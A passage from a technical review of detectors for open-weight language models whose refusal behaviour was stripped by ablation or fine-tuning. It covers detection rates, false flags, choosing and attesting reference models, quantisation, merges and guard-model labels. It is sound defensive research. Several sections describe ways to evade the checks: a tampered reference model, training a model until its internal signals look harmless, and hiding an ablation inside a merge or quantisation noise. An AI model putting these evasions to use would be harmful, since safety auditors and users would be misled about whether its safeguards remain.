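| ρ alone | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 0.83 (0.72–0.91) | 0.27 (0.14–0.43) | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) |
| E1 alone | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 0.72 (0.60–0.82) | 0.11 (0.03–0.22) | 0.81 (0.73–0.88) |
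| Messenger's scanner, Tier 2 | 0.66 (0.55–0.77) | 0.42 (0.30–0.56) | 0.20 (0.09–0.34) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) |

Combining the signals raised AUROC by 0.10 over ρ alone (interval 0.04 to 0.18) and by 0.04 over E1 alone (0.005 to 0.09). The second interval barely excludes zero, but the benefit is clearer on held-out families, where the combined detector caught about 51 of the 57 uncensored models and E1 alone caught about 41, with the same number of false positives. A model fitted to weight the two signals did no better than adding them. Hurtado also checked whether including each tested model in the population averages had inflated the result, and AUROC was 0.948 with or without it.

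The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 94 models as independent draws. Makers often start from the same few originals and use the same tools, and some publish identical weights under two names, as DreamFast found among the Gemma 4 derivatives. The held-out test is also easier than it sounds, because the DeepSeek-trained Qwen models share an architecture with the ordinary Qwen models. Hurtado acknowledges that the cut-off is not guaranteed to carry over to a new architecture.

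### Misses and false alarms

At its in-sample cut-off, the detector caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models (93%) and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless edits. The paper's abstract places the four misses next to the held-out accuracy, but a held-out detection rate of 0.90 implies about six. All four were ordinary ablations whose ρ and E1 put them among the harmless edits. Hurtado doesn't explain why, but their makers may have edited only a few layers, and averaging over the middle third of the stack can dilute such a narrow edit.

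The in-sample false positives came from two kinds of edit:

| Harmless edit | Models | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction fine-tune | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| Merge | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Instruction-tuned release | 2 | 0 |

Hurtado concludes that false positives concentrate in merges. Merges did have a higher false positive rate than fine-tunes, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the five false positives had fallen at random among the 35 fine-tunes and merges, two or more would have been merges about 38% of the time.

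The detector may have been right about some of the five models. Hurtado classed the 37 models as harmless by the type of edit, and his counts imply that the guard never judged their answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, and a merged model can inherit a loss of refusal from an uncensored parent. Running the guard on the five would show whether the detector was wrong about them.

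### Re-testing Messenger's scanner

The same evaluation was the first sizeable test of Messenger's scanner on other people's harmless edits, which Messenger had not included. On held-out families, Tier 1, which uses no reference, detected 35% of uncensored models and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. Tier 2, which compares the candidate with a reference, detected 42% and wrongly flagged 20%. Hurtado's false-positive rates for Tier 2 are based on 35 harmless models, two fewer than for his own detector.

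Hurtado attributes the rise in detection from 35% to 42%, and then to 83% for ρ, to comparing the model with a reference. The rise to 42% is a doubtful improvement because Tier 2's false positive rate was also 14 points higher than Tier 1's. Its balanced accuracy was 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 that Tier 1's two rates imply. The larger gain came with ρ, which projects both models onto the reference's direction instead of fitting a new direction to each one.

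Hurtado's re-test may also understate how well Tier 2 works. He describes his version as anchoring σ to the reference and doesn't mention the direction similarity that Messenger's Tier 2 also requires. If he left it out, he tested only half of the check.

### How many flags would be right

A detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 11% do not tell a hub how many of its flags will be correct. That also depends on how many of the models it scans have lost their refusals. If p is that proportion, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

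share of flags that are right = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

Take 10,000 uploads of which 1%, or 100, are stripped of refusal. The audit flags 90 of these. It also flags 11% of the other 9,900, which is 1,089 models. Of the 1,179 flags, only about 8% are right. The same rates look very different when stripped models are common:

| Stripped models among 10,000 uploads | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
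| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 550 | 89% |

Hurtado's test set was 61% uncensored, so its results resemble the bottom row of the table. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are correct as the cut-off loosens, and it depends on the mixture of models in the test set. Hurtado's was 0.97, where random guessing would have scored 0.61. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture, so an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with every row.

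The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the true rates fall within Hurtado's intervals. At 1% prevalence, 24% of flags would be correct at the favourable ends (96% detection and 3% false positives), and 4% at the unfavourable ends (81% and 22%).

The proportion of safety-modified models depends on which models are being checked. Messenger cites a survey by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 repositories of such models on Hugging Face, which would be 1% of a collection of about 861,000. The proportion is much higher for a company choosing among models advertised as uncensored, though that company has little need for a detector. It is low for a hub scanning every upload, where there are many harmless derivatives. By July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B alone. If all of them were harmless, a false-positive rate of 11% would produce at least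 330 false flags.

Even if only 1% of 10,000 models have had refusal removed, the audit narrows the search. Reviewing the 1,179 flagged models would find 90 of the 100 stripped ones, leaving 10 among the 8,821 unflagged models. Hurtado proposes treating a flag as a reason to review a model, not to reject it.

If 1% of models have had refusal removed and the detector still catches 90% of them, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. A test set of 37 harmless models is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false flags among them, the true rate could be as high as about 8% at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1% would take roughly 300 harmless models with no false flags.

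## Establishing which original to compare against

The weight difference ΔW, the direction similarity and the activation gap ratio ρ all measure how much a candidate model differs from a reference model. If the checker picks the wrong reference model, or one that someone has tampered with, these metrics will measure a different change from the one the checker wants to find.

### The wrong release

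Developers often publish both the pretrained base model and the chat model they trained from it, so a checker can easily pick the wrong one. Hurtado tested this mistake on one ablated Qwen3 chat model. E1 was 1.0 when he compared the ablated model with the chat model it was made from, and 0.77 when he compared it with the pretrained base. The lower value is still above his cut-off of 0.5 for E1 alone, and he counts the edit as detected.

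E1 fell because ΔW now contained two changes, the developer's post-training and the ablation:

W_base − W_candidate = (W_base − W_chat) + r(rᵀW_chat)

Post-training spreads its change over many components, so if that change barely overlaps with the ablation's, E1 is roughly the ablation's share of the combined energy. An E1 of 0.77 would then mean that post-training contributed about 0.3 times as much energy as the ablation.

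Hurtado's result shows only that comparing against the base model can be harmless. With other models, the same mistake may hide the edit. Altaf measured seven official pairs of base and chat models and found that post-training changed the weights by between 1% and 13% of their size. Suppose an ablation changes a matrix by 2%, which is within the range Abliterlitics found for Gemma 4. If post-training changed it by 1%, E1 against the base model is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If post-training changed it by 5%, E1 is 4/(4 + 25), or 0.14, and the checker misses the edit.

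Hurtado gives no ρ for this test, but the wrong reference could also distort ρ. Suppose the harmful-benign gap is 4 in the chat model, 1 in the base model and 0.8 in the ablated model, all along the same direction. Then ρ is 0.2 against the chat model but 0.8 against the base model, so the ablated model would pass as intact if compared with the base. Two of the three base models that Messenger scanned separated harmful from benign prompts very weakly.

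A published base model may also not be the parent. Altaf compared the instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights across all 112 matrices, so the two did not share a starting point. The true parent seems to be a checkpoint from a separate training run, which has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the instruction-trained model. The model card has no explanation for this, and Altaf has not confirmed the cause with the developers.

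The stable rank of ΔW did not reveal this, as it was 0.077 of the maximum for the unrelated pair and 0.080 for the true parent, compared with 0.336 for random noise. Altaf therefore recommends checking the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights before interpreting their difference. All seven of his base and chat pairs scored at least 0.99, so the check would catch an unrelated model but not Hurtado's mistake. To catch that, a checker could compare the candidate with every official release in the family and choose the closest. An ablation that changes the weights by 2% leaves a cosine of about 0.9998 with the right chat model, whereas post-training that changes them by 10% leaves about 0.995 with the base.

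### Finding the parent when nobody has recorded it

Hugging Face has a metadata field for a model's parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that it is optional and unverified. They cite earlier work that found more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent.

Other text can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) extracted the model names in the body of each model card, and the correct base was among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) combined configuration files with card metadata and obtained a candidate parent for 93.46% of its dataset, but that figure does not measure how many candidates were correct. Both methods rely on text that the uploader controls.

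The weights are harder to misreport. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights at the same positions in every model, so the cosine similarity between two samples estimates the cosine similarity between the full models. It also compares the small normalisation vectors, the singular values, and how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.

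They tested the tool on 13 derivatives whose makers had documented the parent. Given eight possible parents for each, it ranked the right one first every time. None of 107 wrong pairings reached the reporting threshold, although with a sample that size the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. They left wrong parents from the same family out of those 107 because such models do share ancestry, but in a refusal check the most likely mistake is choosing the wrong member of the right family. They note that one fine-tune can match two closely related Mistral versions so evenly that the tool reports a tie.

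Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare weight patterns across layers without running the model. Their score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independently trained models on small benchmarks. It also correctly classified three of ten public Llama 2 checkpoints as related and seven as unrelated. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that the spread of singular values separates families, but that telling close relatives apart requires comparing the directions of the components.

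### Proving that the reference is genuine

An uploader can defeat the comparison by supplying an already altered model as the reference, as Hurtado confirmed with both models he tried. An owner can also escape detection by training a model against the detector, even when the reference is genuine, though Hurtado has shown this for only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

Attestation is verifiable proof that a file is the release it is presented as, which lets a checker detect an altered reference. The publisher signs a manifest listing a hash of each file. The checker recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. *Sentry* (2025) describes this process in Sigstore, a software-signing system that several model-signing projects use. Sigstore puts the hashes into a signed statement that anyone can verify through a public transparency log.

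A signature proves who published a file, but not which of the publisher's files is the right one to compare against. A developer can sign both the base and the chat model, so Hurtado's mistaken comparison would have passed a signature check. A signature also doesn't show that the model refuses anything, and a signed copy of Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 would still comply with nearly every harmful request.

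A signed hash shows only that a modified file doesn't match the original, because changing a single bit produces an unrelated hash. A translation fine-tune and an ablation therefore fail the check in the same way. Hashing each tensor separately would show which tensors changed, but not the size or purpose of the changes. In the narrowest of the Gemma 4 12B ablations, 12 of 666 tensor hashes would differ. When a candidate has been modified, a signed hash is mainly useful for verifying the reference weights that the checker subtracts from the candidate's.

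The reference includes more than weights, because activation checks depend on how the software turns a prompt into tokens. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) hashed every weight file, configuration, tokenizer and chat template in two official models and their ablated counterparts. The Qwen pair's chat templates differed as files but produced identical text for the prompts used. In an initial run, however, an ablated model received its system prompt wrapped in stray brackets and symbols. A checker who missed such a difference could mistake its effect for that of the edit.

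For modified models, the equivalent of a signed hash is a signed lineage record, in which each maker links the hash of the output to the hash of the input. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that everyone who fine-tunes or quantises a model needs to attest their own contribution, and that current systems handle combined contributions poorly. A record signed only by the maker still relies on the maker's word. Hurtado's stronger option is hardware attestation, in which a trusted chip signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

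Hurtado also advises hubs to reject references that uploaders nominate, so that an attempted bypass fails attestation instead of going unnoticed. A hub could keep its own list of signed releases and use a lineage tool to choose among them. He suggests, but has not tested, running the refusal audit on the declared parent too. That audit also needs a reference, so the hub must already have a trusted model further up the chain. Without one, it can ask the parent harmful questions, but an official release that rarely refuses would be hard to distinguish from a stripped one.

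### Quantised copies

Many people run quantised copies, which are often made by third parties, and their hashes never match the developer's. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether anyone could prove that such a copy came from a given original by repeating the quantisation and comparing the two files bit for bit. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Of the 198 that qualified, none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation, although the full-precision weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148.

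The missing information was often recoverable. Liu and Tsai took eight quantised files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. After they supplied the publisher's choice of precision for each tensor and one compiler setting, seven of the eight matched on one type of processor and five on another. The compiler setting controls whether a build rounds a multiplication and an addition together or separately, which changes some stored values.

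A match proves that the file is a faithful copy, so the checker can audit its source instead. A mismatch proves little, since four honest rebuilds of another model produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. A quantiser could also sign the finished file, but Liu and Tsai point out that the signature would show who made it, not whether it was faithful to the original.

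When an exact match is impossible, the checker has to subtract the weights, and the quantised candidate's rounding error E_cand enters the result:

measured difference = ΔW − E_cand

Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit Mistral 7B and its 16-bit parent. That implies a rounding error of about 6.3% of the size of the weights, about three times the change made by a 2% ablation. They warn that at this precision a quantised copy and a light fine-tune look alike.

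The checker can reduce the noise by quantising the reference in the same way as the candidate. The measured difference is then ΔW + E_ref − E_cand, and similar weights tend to round similarly, so the two errors partly cancel. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested this on fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The cosine between the rounding errors of the original and the fine-tuned model was 0.88 with one 4-bit method and 0.96 with another. If two errors have equal size and cosine c, their difference has 2 − 2c times the energy of either one, which is 0.24 or 0.08 here.

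The table applies these figures to the ablation of 2%. It combines measurements from different models and methods, so it shows only the rough size of the effect. Energies are in ten-thousandths of the original matrix's energy.

| Comparison | Energy of the ablation | Energy of the rounding noise | E1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models at 16 bits | 4 | close to 0 | about 1 |
| 4-bit candidate, 16-bit reference | 4 | 40 | 0.09 |
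| Both at 4 bits, error cosine 0.88 | 4 | 9.6 | 0.29 |
| Both at 4 bits, error cosine 0.96 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.56 |

The table looks less reassuring than Masud and Shefa's finding that more than 99% of the fine-tuning difference survived quantisation. They measured how much of the difference remained along its original direction, not how much noise surrounded it, so an ablation could survive almost completely and still score below Hurtado's cut-off for E1.

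A better test would still detect the ablation. By Altaf's noise formula, the strongest component of random noise in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 0.1% of the noise's energy. In the second row of the table, that component's energy is 0.04, a hundredth of the ablation's. A checker could therefore simulate the rounding and look for components stronger than any the rounding produces. Altaf uses this threshold, called a "rounding floor", for 16-bit files, where rounding can also matter. In the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, 39% and 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero, and only 13% and 3% of the components rose above the floor.

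Storing weights at low precision can also remove part of an edit. In one ablated release, 92% to 100% of the intended removal survived in most of the edited matrices, but only 52% survived in 28 matrices stored at 4 bits, according to the model card cited in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026). By contrast, *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) found that another 4-bit method kept a fine-tuning change almost intact, with a median survival ratio of 1.02 per weight. It also explains that a change much smaller than the gap between adjacent 4-bit values can vanish.

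Hurtado's harmless models included no quantised copies, so it is unknown how often his detector would flag a harmless one. Messenger found that quantisation barely changed class separation in one official model, which suggests that activation checks may handle quantisation better than E1.

### Merges with several parents

A merged model has no single original. If the checker subtracts only one parent, ΔW also contains whatever the other parents contributed. Suppose a maker averages an ablated model with a medical fine-tune of the same original. If the ablation changed a matrix by 2% and the fine-tune changed it by 5%, averaging halves those changes to 1% and 2.5%. E1 measured against the original is then about 1/(1 + 6.25), or 0.14, which hides the ablation.

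The checker can do better by rebuilding the merge from trusted versions of its parents. Most merging methods produce roughly a weighted average of the parents. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the weights by finding the mixture of candidate parents that best fits the sampled values. They require the weights to add up to 1, because the parents are so similar that an unconstrained fit gives meaningless answers. For a merge of three models with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

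In the medical example, the checker would subtract an equal mixture of the official model and the medical fine-tune, leaving only half the ablation, with an E1 of 1. This extension is inferred from the algebra, and Bin Adil and Aamir did not test it on refusal removal. It also requires knowing the parents. When they left one model's true parent off the candidate list, the fit gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44, which reflected the model's ancestry rather than its recipe.

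Some merging methods also discard parts of each parent's changes, sometimes at random. In the three-parent example, this left noise about as large as the fine-tuning changes, and the tool did not certify the model as a merge even though it had estimated the weights well. Noise of that size could also hide an ablation.

### Refusal directions as family fingerprints

Xu and Sheng build their family fingerprints from activations instead of weights. They compute a unit-length refusal direction at each layer from about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, average the directions over the middle 90% of layers, and rescale the average to unit length. This gives one vector per model, which they compare with the vectors of known base models by cosine similarity.

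Xu and Sheng also compress the vector into 512 bits using random planes through the origin, with each bit recording which side of a plane the vector lies on. On average, two vectors at an angle θ agree on a fraction 1 − θ/180° of the bits. Vectors at right angles agree on half, and they rescale the score so that half counts as 0.

The method identified the correct family for all 76 derivatives in the test, which covered quantised copies, LoRA adapters, fine-tunes and merges from six families. With no errors in 76, the true error rate could still be about 4%. Every derivative came from one of the six families, so the test did not show whether the method can recognise a model from outside them. The suggested rule is to reject any model whose best similarity is below 0.2. Among eight independently trained models, no pair scored above 0.031. Two earlier methods that compare weights or activations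 also made no mistakes on the 48 derivatives used for the comparison.

Xu and Sheng argue that the same fingerprint can reveal safety tampering, because their two models with broken refusals scored about 0.5. A cut-off of 0.55 would separate those two from all 28 ordinary derivatives in their main comparison. It would also flag their pruned Llama and narrowly pass a distilled Llama, which scored 0.57 against a quantised copy of the original.

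Two positive examples are too few to establish a cut-off, and the comparison may have used the wrong reference. Both models are derivatives of Llama 3 8B, but the only original 8B Llama that Xu and Sheng list is Llama 3.1, so some of the drop may come from the difference between the two releases. Judging by Messenger's ablated Llama, ablation alone can cause a drop of this size, but his ablated Gemma stayed well within the range of Xu and Sheng's ordinary fine-tunes. He compared layers one at a time, so his figures and theirs are not exactly equivalent.

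A fingerprint can identify a model's family even after large changes because unrelated models score near 0, so a similarity of 0.5 still points clearly to the right parent. Detecting refusal removal is harder because ordinary edits also lower the similarity, and some ablations barely affect it. A drop in similarity would be stronger evidence of removal if the checker also knew how much the weights had changed. Pruning and distillation change the weights heavily, whereas a typical ablation leaves their cosine similarity with the original near 0.9998. A model with almost unchanged weights and a sharply turned refusal direction would deserve a closer look, but light fine-tunes could produce the same combination, and no published test has measured how often they do.

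## What a removed-refusal flag says about a model's behaviour

When an audit flags a derivative, a reader could conclude that its maker altered the refusal mechanism, that the model now complies with harmful requests, or that the model is dangerous. The second and third conclusions each need evidence beyond what supports the one before.

A checker can establish that a model's refusal mechanism was altered by comparing the model with a genuine reference and finding both a weight change and a smaller gap between harmful and benign prompts along the refusal direction. To establish that the model complies with harmful requests, a checker has to collect its answers to such requests and have people or a guard model judge them. How dangerous the model is also depends on whether the answers are correct, whether they help a person more than other available sources would, and who uses the model. Neither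 Messenger nor Hurtado measured any of these last three factors.

A model may still refuse some harmful requests after its refusal mechanism has been edited. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed the refusal direction from both writer matrices of one layer in an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model. On held-out harmful requests, OLMo's refusal rate fell from 57.5% to 0 and Qwen's from 100% to 0, but Llama's fell only from 90% to 47.5%. Many public ablations edit more layers and might have removed more of Llama's refusals. Still, a weight check that correctly detected the edit in all three models would have been little help in predicting how often each one refuses.

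### How well class separation predicts compliance

Messenger compared the class separation σ of his 14 models with their compliance rates on the same 20 JailbreakBench requests. The requests covered nine categories, such as fraud, malware and harassment, and he searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases. Models with a wider separation on harmful content tended to comply less. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.546 (p = 0.043). The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' rank order, was −0.423 (p = 0.13) and not significant.

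A Pearson correlation of −0.546 means that σ accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With 14 models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.83 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The scanner's reference-free check uses a different score, the lowest σ among its three concepts, for which the correlations were −0.505 (p = 0.065) and −0.273 (p = 0.34). Only one of the four reported correlations is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it isn't for the score the check uses.

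The relationship comes almost entirely from differences between groups of models. Among the six official releases other than Mistral, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.04. Three models with nearly identical σ behaved completely differently:

| Model | σ, harmful content | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4.55 | 57% |
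| Ablated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 | 100% |

A low reading was much more informative than a high one. All five models below 2σ complied with 75% to 95% of the requests, whereas the eight above 3.5σ ranged from 5% to 100%. Leaving out the ablated Gemma and DarkIdol (the uncensored fine-tune with intact activations) would strengthen the Pearson correlation to about −0.74, but those are the two models a checker would most want to detect.

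### An official release that barely refuses

Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 has a σ of 1.39, with a 95% interval of 0.95 to 2.74, and complied with 95% of the requests. The scanner rated it CRITICAL, which Messenger counts as a success because the name "Instruct" suggested a safer model. The rating matched the model's behaviour, but it is not evidence of tampering, because the weights are the developer's own.

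Comparing the model with its official release gives the opposite result. The weight difference is zero in every matrix and ρ is exactly 1, so an audit like Hurtado's would find nothing removed. Both results are correct because one check tests for a separation between harmful and benign prompts, while the other tests for a change from the official release. A company that wants a model that refuses should reject this one, but a hub looking for tampered uploads has no reason to flag it.

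Derivatives of such a release are harder to judge. If the reference's harmful-benign gap is small, dividing by it makes ρ sensitive to small changes unrelated to refusal. Hurtado's evaluation included no Mistral models, so it doesn't show how often this would cause an error.

The two Llama base models also complied with most requests, although nobody had removed refusal behaviour from them. Their compliance rates may be somewhat inflated, because the phrase search may count an answer with no refusal phrase as compliance even when the model has only continued the text of the request.

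To show that an edit increased compliance, a checker also needs the original model's compliance rate, because some official releases already comply with more than half of the requests. In the broader Sokhansanj survey, safety-modified models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B. Adding either direction to the activations can make a model refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't tell from refusals alone that the two directions play different roles.

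The researchers therefore designed a test in which the model should answer "yes" when it recognises harm. After each request they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, Qwen 2 7B normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched the reply to "Certainly", meaning the model now classified the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the model's classification, but subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

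Ablation seems to leave this recognition intact. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* edited three models, and in all three a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) still distinguished moral content with perfect accuracy. The OLMo model's explicit moral judgements also hardly changed, scoring 0.75 before the edit and 0.73 after.

For a detector that measures only refusal, a low ρ therefore means that the model responds differently to harmful requests, not that it has stopped recognising them. Hurtado acknowledges that a normal ρ doesn't show that a model is harmless. He suggests adding a measurement along the harmfulness direction, which might flag a model that the refusal check missed. But if removing refusals leaves that direction intact, the measurement would be much the same for an original model and its uncensored derivative. It would then help only when combined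 with the model's answers, to show that the model complied with a request it represented as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with harmful requests they hadn't seen in training, but their refusal and harmfulness signals changed little. A detector that measures the refusal direction could therefore fail to flag a model that fine-tuning has made compliant.

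They also built a monitor, Latent Guard, from the surviving harmfulness signal. It compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and known harmless requests, and classifies the request by whichever is closer across the layers. The hardest test for it consists of harmful requests that the model itself had accepted:

| Model | Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
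| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 54.6% | 59.4% |

In two of the three models, Latent Guard caught only slightly more than half of these requests, so much of the recognition does not survive. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) later compared monitors of this kind with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate and found that the monitors had no advantage. The monitors also screen requests, so they can't replace a check for whether someone altered the model.

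### Where the labels come from

A detector's accuracy depends on the labels it is scored against. Hurtado took these labels from Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter guard model that labels each answer separately for safety and refusal. Each candidate model generated up to 256 tokens per harmful request.

He is unclear about whether safety or refusal labels determined which models counted as uncensored. His appendix defines an uncensored model as one whose answers the guard labels unsafe, but elsewhere he describes the labels as based on refusal. A model that complies without writing anything harmful would count as uncensored under a refusal label but not under a safety label. He also doesn't say how many unsafe answers make a model uncensored.

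His second guard, Granite Guardian, gave the same label to 55 of the 59 models it judged, or 93%. Two guards that both call most models uncensored will often agree by chance, which Cohen's κ corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

His κ of 0.78, with 93% raw agreement, implies a chance agreement of about 69%, which in turn implies that only about 11 of the 59 models counted as clean. Four disagreements is a large number relative to 11 clean models, even though it is a small share of all 59.

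In three of the four disagreements, the model complied but the second guard found nothing harmful in its answers. The fourth disagreement, over a reasoning model, was the reverse. Hurtado concludes that the guards differ because one judges refusal and the other harm. That explanation holds only if the refusal label decided his classification, and his appendix suggests that it didn't.

Agreement between two guards also doesn't show that either is right. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two automatic judges with human labels on 185 responses to harmful requests. For refusal, the judges matched the human labels on 182 and 183 responses (κ of 0.92 and 0.95). For unsafe compliance, they matched on 178 and 177 (κ of 0.78 and 0.76), marking six and seven safe answers as unsafe and missing one unsafe answer each. A guard can therefore recognise refusal more reliably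 than harm, and it may overstate how often a model gives unsafe answers.

Guards from the Qwen family have had a similar check, though without human labels. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 84.8% to 91.2% of 467 responses. Hurtado's labels summarise many answers per model, so occasional errors matter less than they would for single responses, but a consistent bias would remain.

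The reliability of LLM judges also varies with the type of request and what is being judged. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports κ values of about 0.9 for judging refusal in answers about violence and extremism. When judging the safety of answers about operational misuse, one pair of judges agreed on 84.6% of responses but had a κ of 0.02, because both gave most answers the same label and hardly agreed on the exceptions.

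Messenger's phrase search is simpler than a guard model and can mistake a change of wording for a change of behaviour. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) switched off a group of internal features in Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on prompts about itself. Refusals fell from 100% to 35% according to a phrase-based classifier, but a language-model judge found that 90% of the answers were still refusals or deflections and that the model disclosed little more than before. An audit in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* found that when phrase-based refusal labels for OLMoE 1B-7B disagreed with the labels of most other models, most of the phrase-based labels were wrong, though these were deliberately difficult cases. Messenger spot-checked his own labels and judged them accurate, but gives no error rate.

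Even a correct compliance label does not measure how harmful the answers are, because a model that has stopped refusing may give vague, evasive or incorrect ones.

### Behavioural tests compared with internal scans

Messenger estimates how long his scanner takes compared with the usual behavioural tests. The table also includes his 20-request test, which he ran on every model.

| Check | Time per model | Prompts or passes | What it can miss |
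| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation scan | 10 to 40 seconds | 96 | Fine-tunes that leave the activations intact |
| 20 harmful requests | 2 to 3 minutes | 20 | Harmful behaviour outside a small sample |
| HarmBench | 30 to 60 minutes | More than 1,000 | Models trained to refuse its prompts |
| Manual testing by experts | Hours to days | 100 to more than 1,000 | Anything the testers don't think to try |

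The scan is about 50 to 350 times faster than HarmBench, but only a couple of minutes faster than the 20-request test. In Messenger's own set, the 20-request test was also better at finding compliant models. It identified DarkIdol and the ablated Gemma as compliant, though both had passed the scanner's reference-free check.

A short test is much better at showing that a model complies with harmful requests than at showing that it reliably refuses them. If a model refuses all 20 requests in a test, its true compliance rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Refusing 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for requests like those in the test. A model can also refuse in English but comply in another language, or refuse as expected until a prompt contains a secret trigger. The result also depends on the set-up, since a system prompt used in the test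 may be absent when someone else runs the model.

With internal checks, nobody has to store or judge dangerous answers. A weight comparison can also reveal an edit whose effects the test prompts don't trigger. But these checks cover only the structure they measure. Messenger excludes changes confined to the layer that chooses output words, and problems such as bias and deception that his three concepts don't represent.

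He argues that a scan is harder to evade than a benchmark, because a model's maker would have to preserve the geometry of its activations as well as make it refuse known prompts. Hurtado's experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model weakens that argument. He trained the model until both of his internal signals looked harmless, but the guard still classified its answers to all 20 held-out harmful requests as unsafe, so asking it harmful questions would have exposed it. An internal check should help most with a model trained to refuse familiar test prompts while complying with others, but neither researcher tested such a model.

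### What else ablation changes

A flagged model may also differ from its original on tasks unrelated to harmful requests, though its general knowledge is usually preserved. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) ablated the refusal direction in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested each on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Five scores changed by less than one percentage point, and the sixth, for Qwen3 32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. Ablating a random direction also changed the scores by less than a point.

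Other edits do more damage. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) ablated a military model until it refused only 7 of 100 test requests. Its scores on general tasks fell by an average of 12.3% relative to the original, and by 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This happened even though its output probabilities changed little on the prompts used for tuning, which normally suggests an edit that does little damage.

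*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a draft by an independent researcher, looked for changes in judgement rather than ability. It compared the official Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with ablated versions by a single maker. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' reports and a debate, and predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made every prediction five times for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, giving 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total.

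The original models did not refuse in any of their 10,800 decisions, so the edits had no refusals to remove in this task. The table gives the change from original to ablated model, with 95% intervals calculated by resampling whole weeks.

| Measure | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions that the share would rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
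| Length of the model's self-criticism | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

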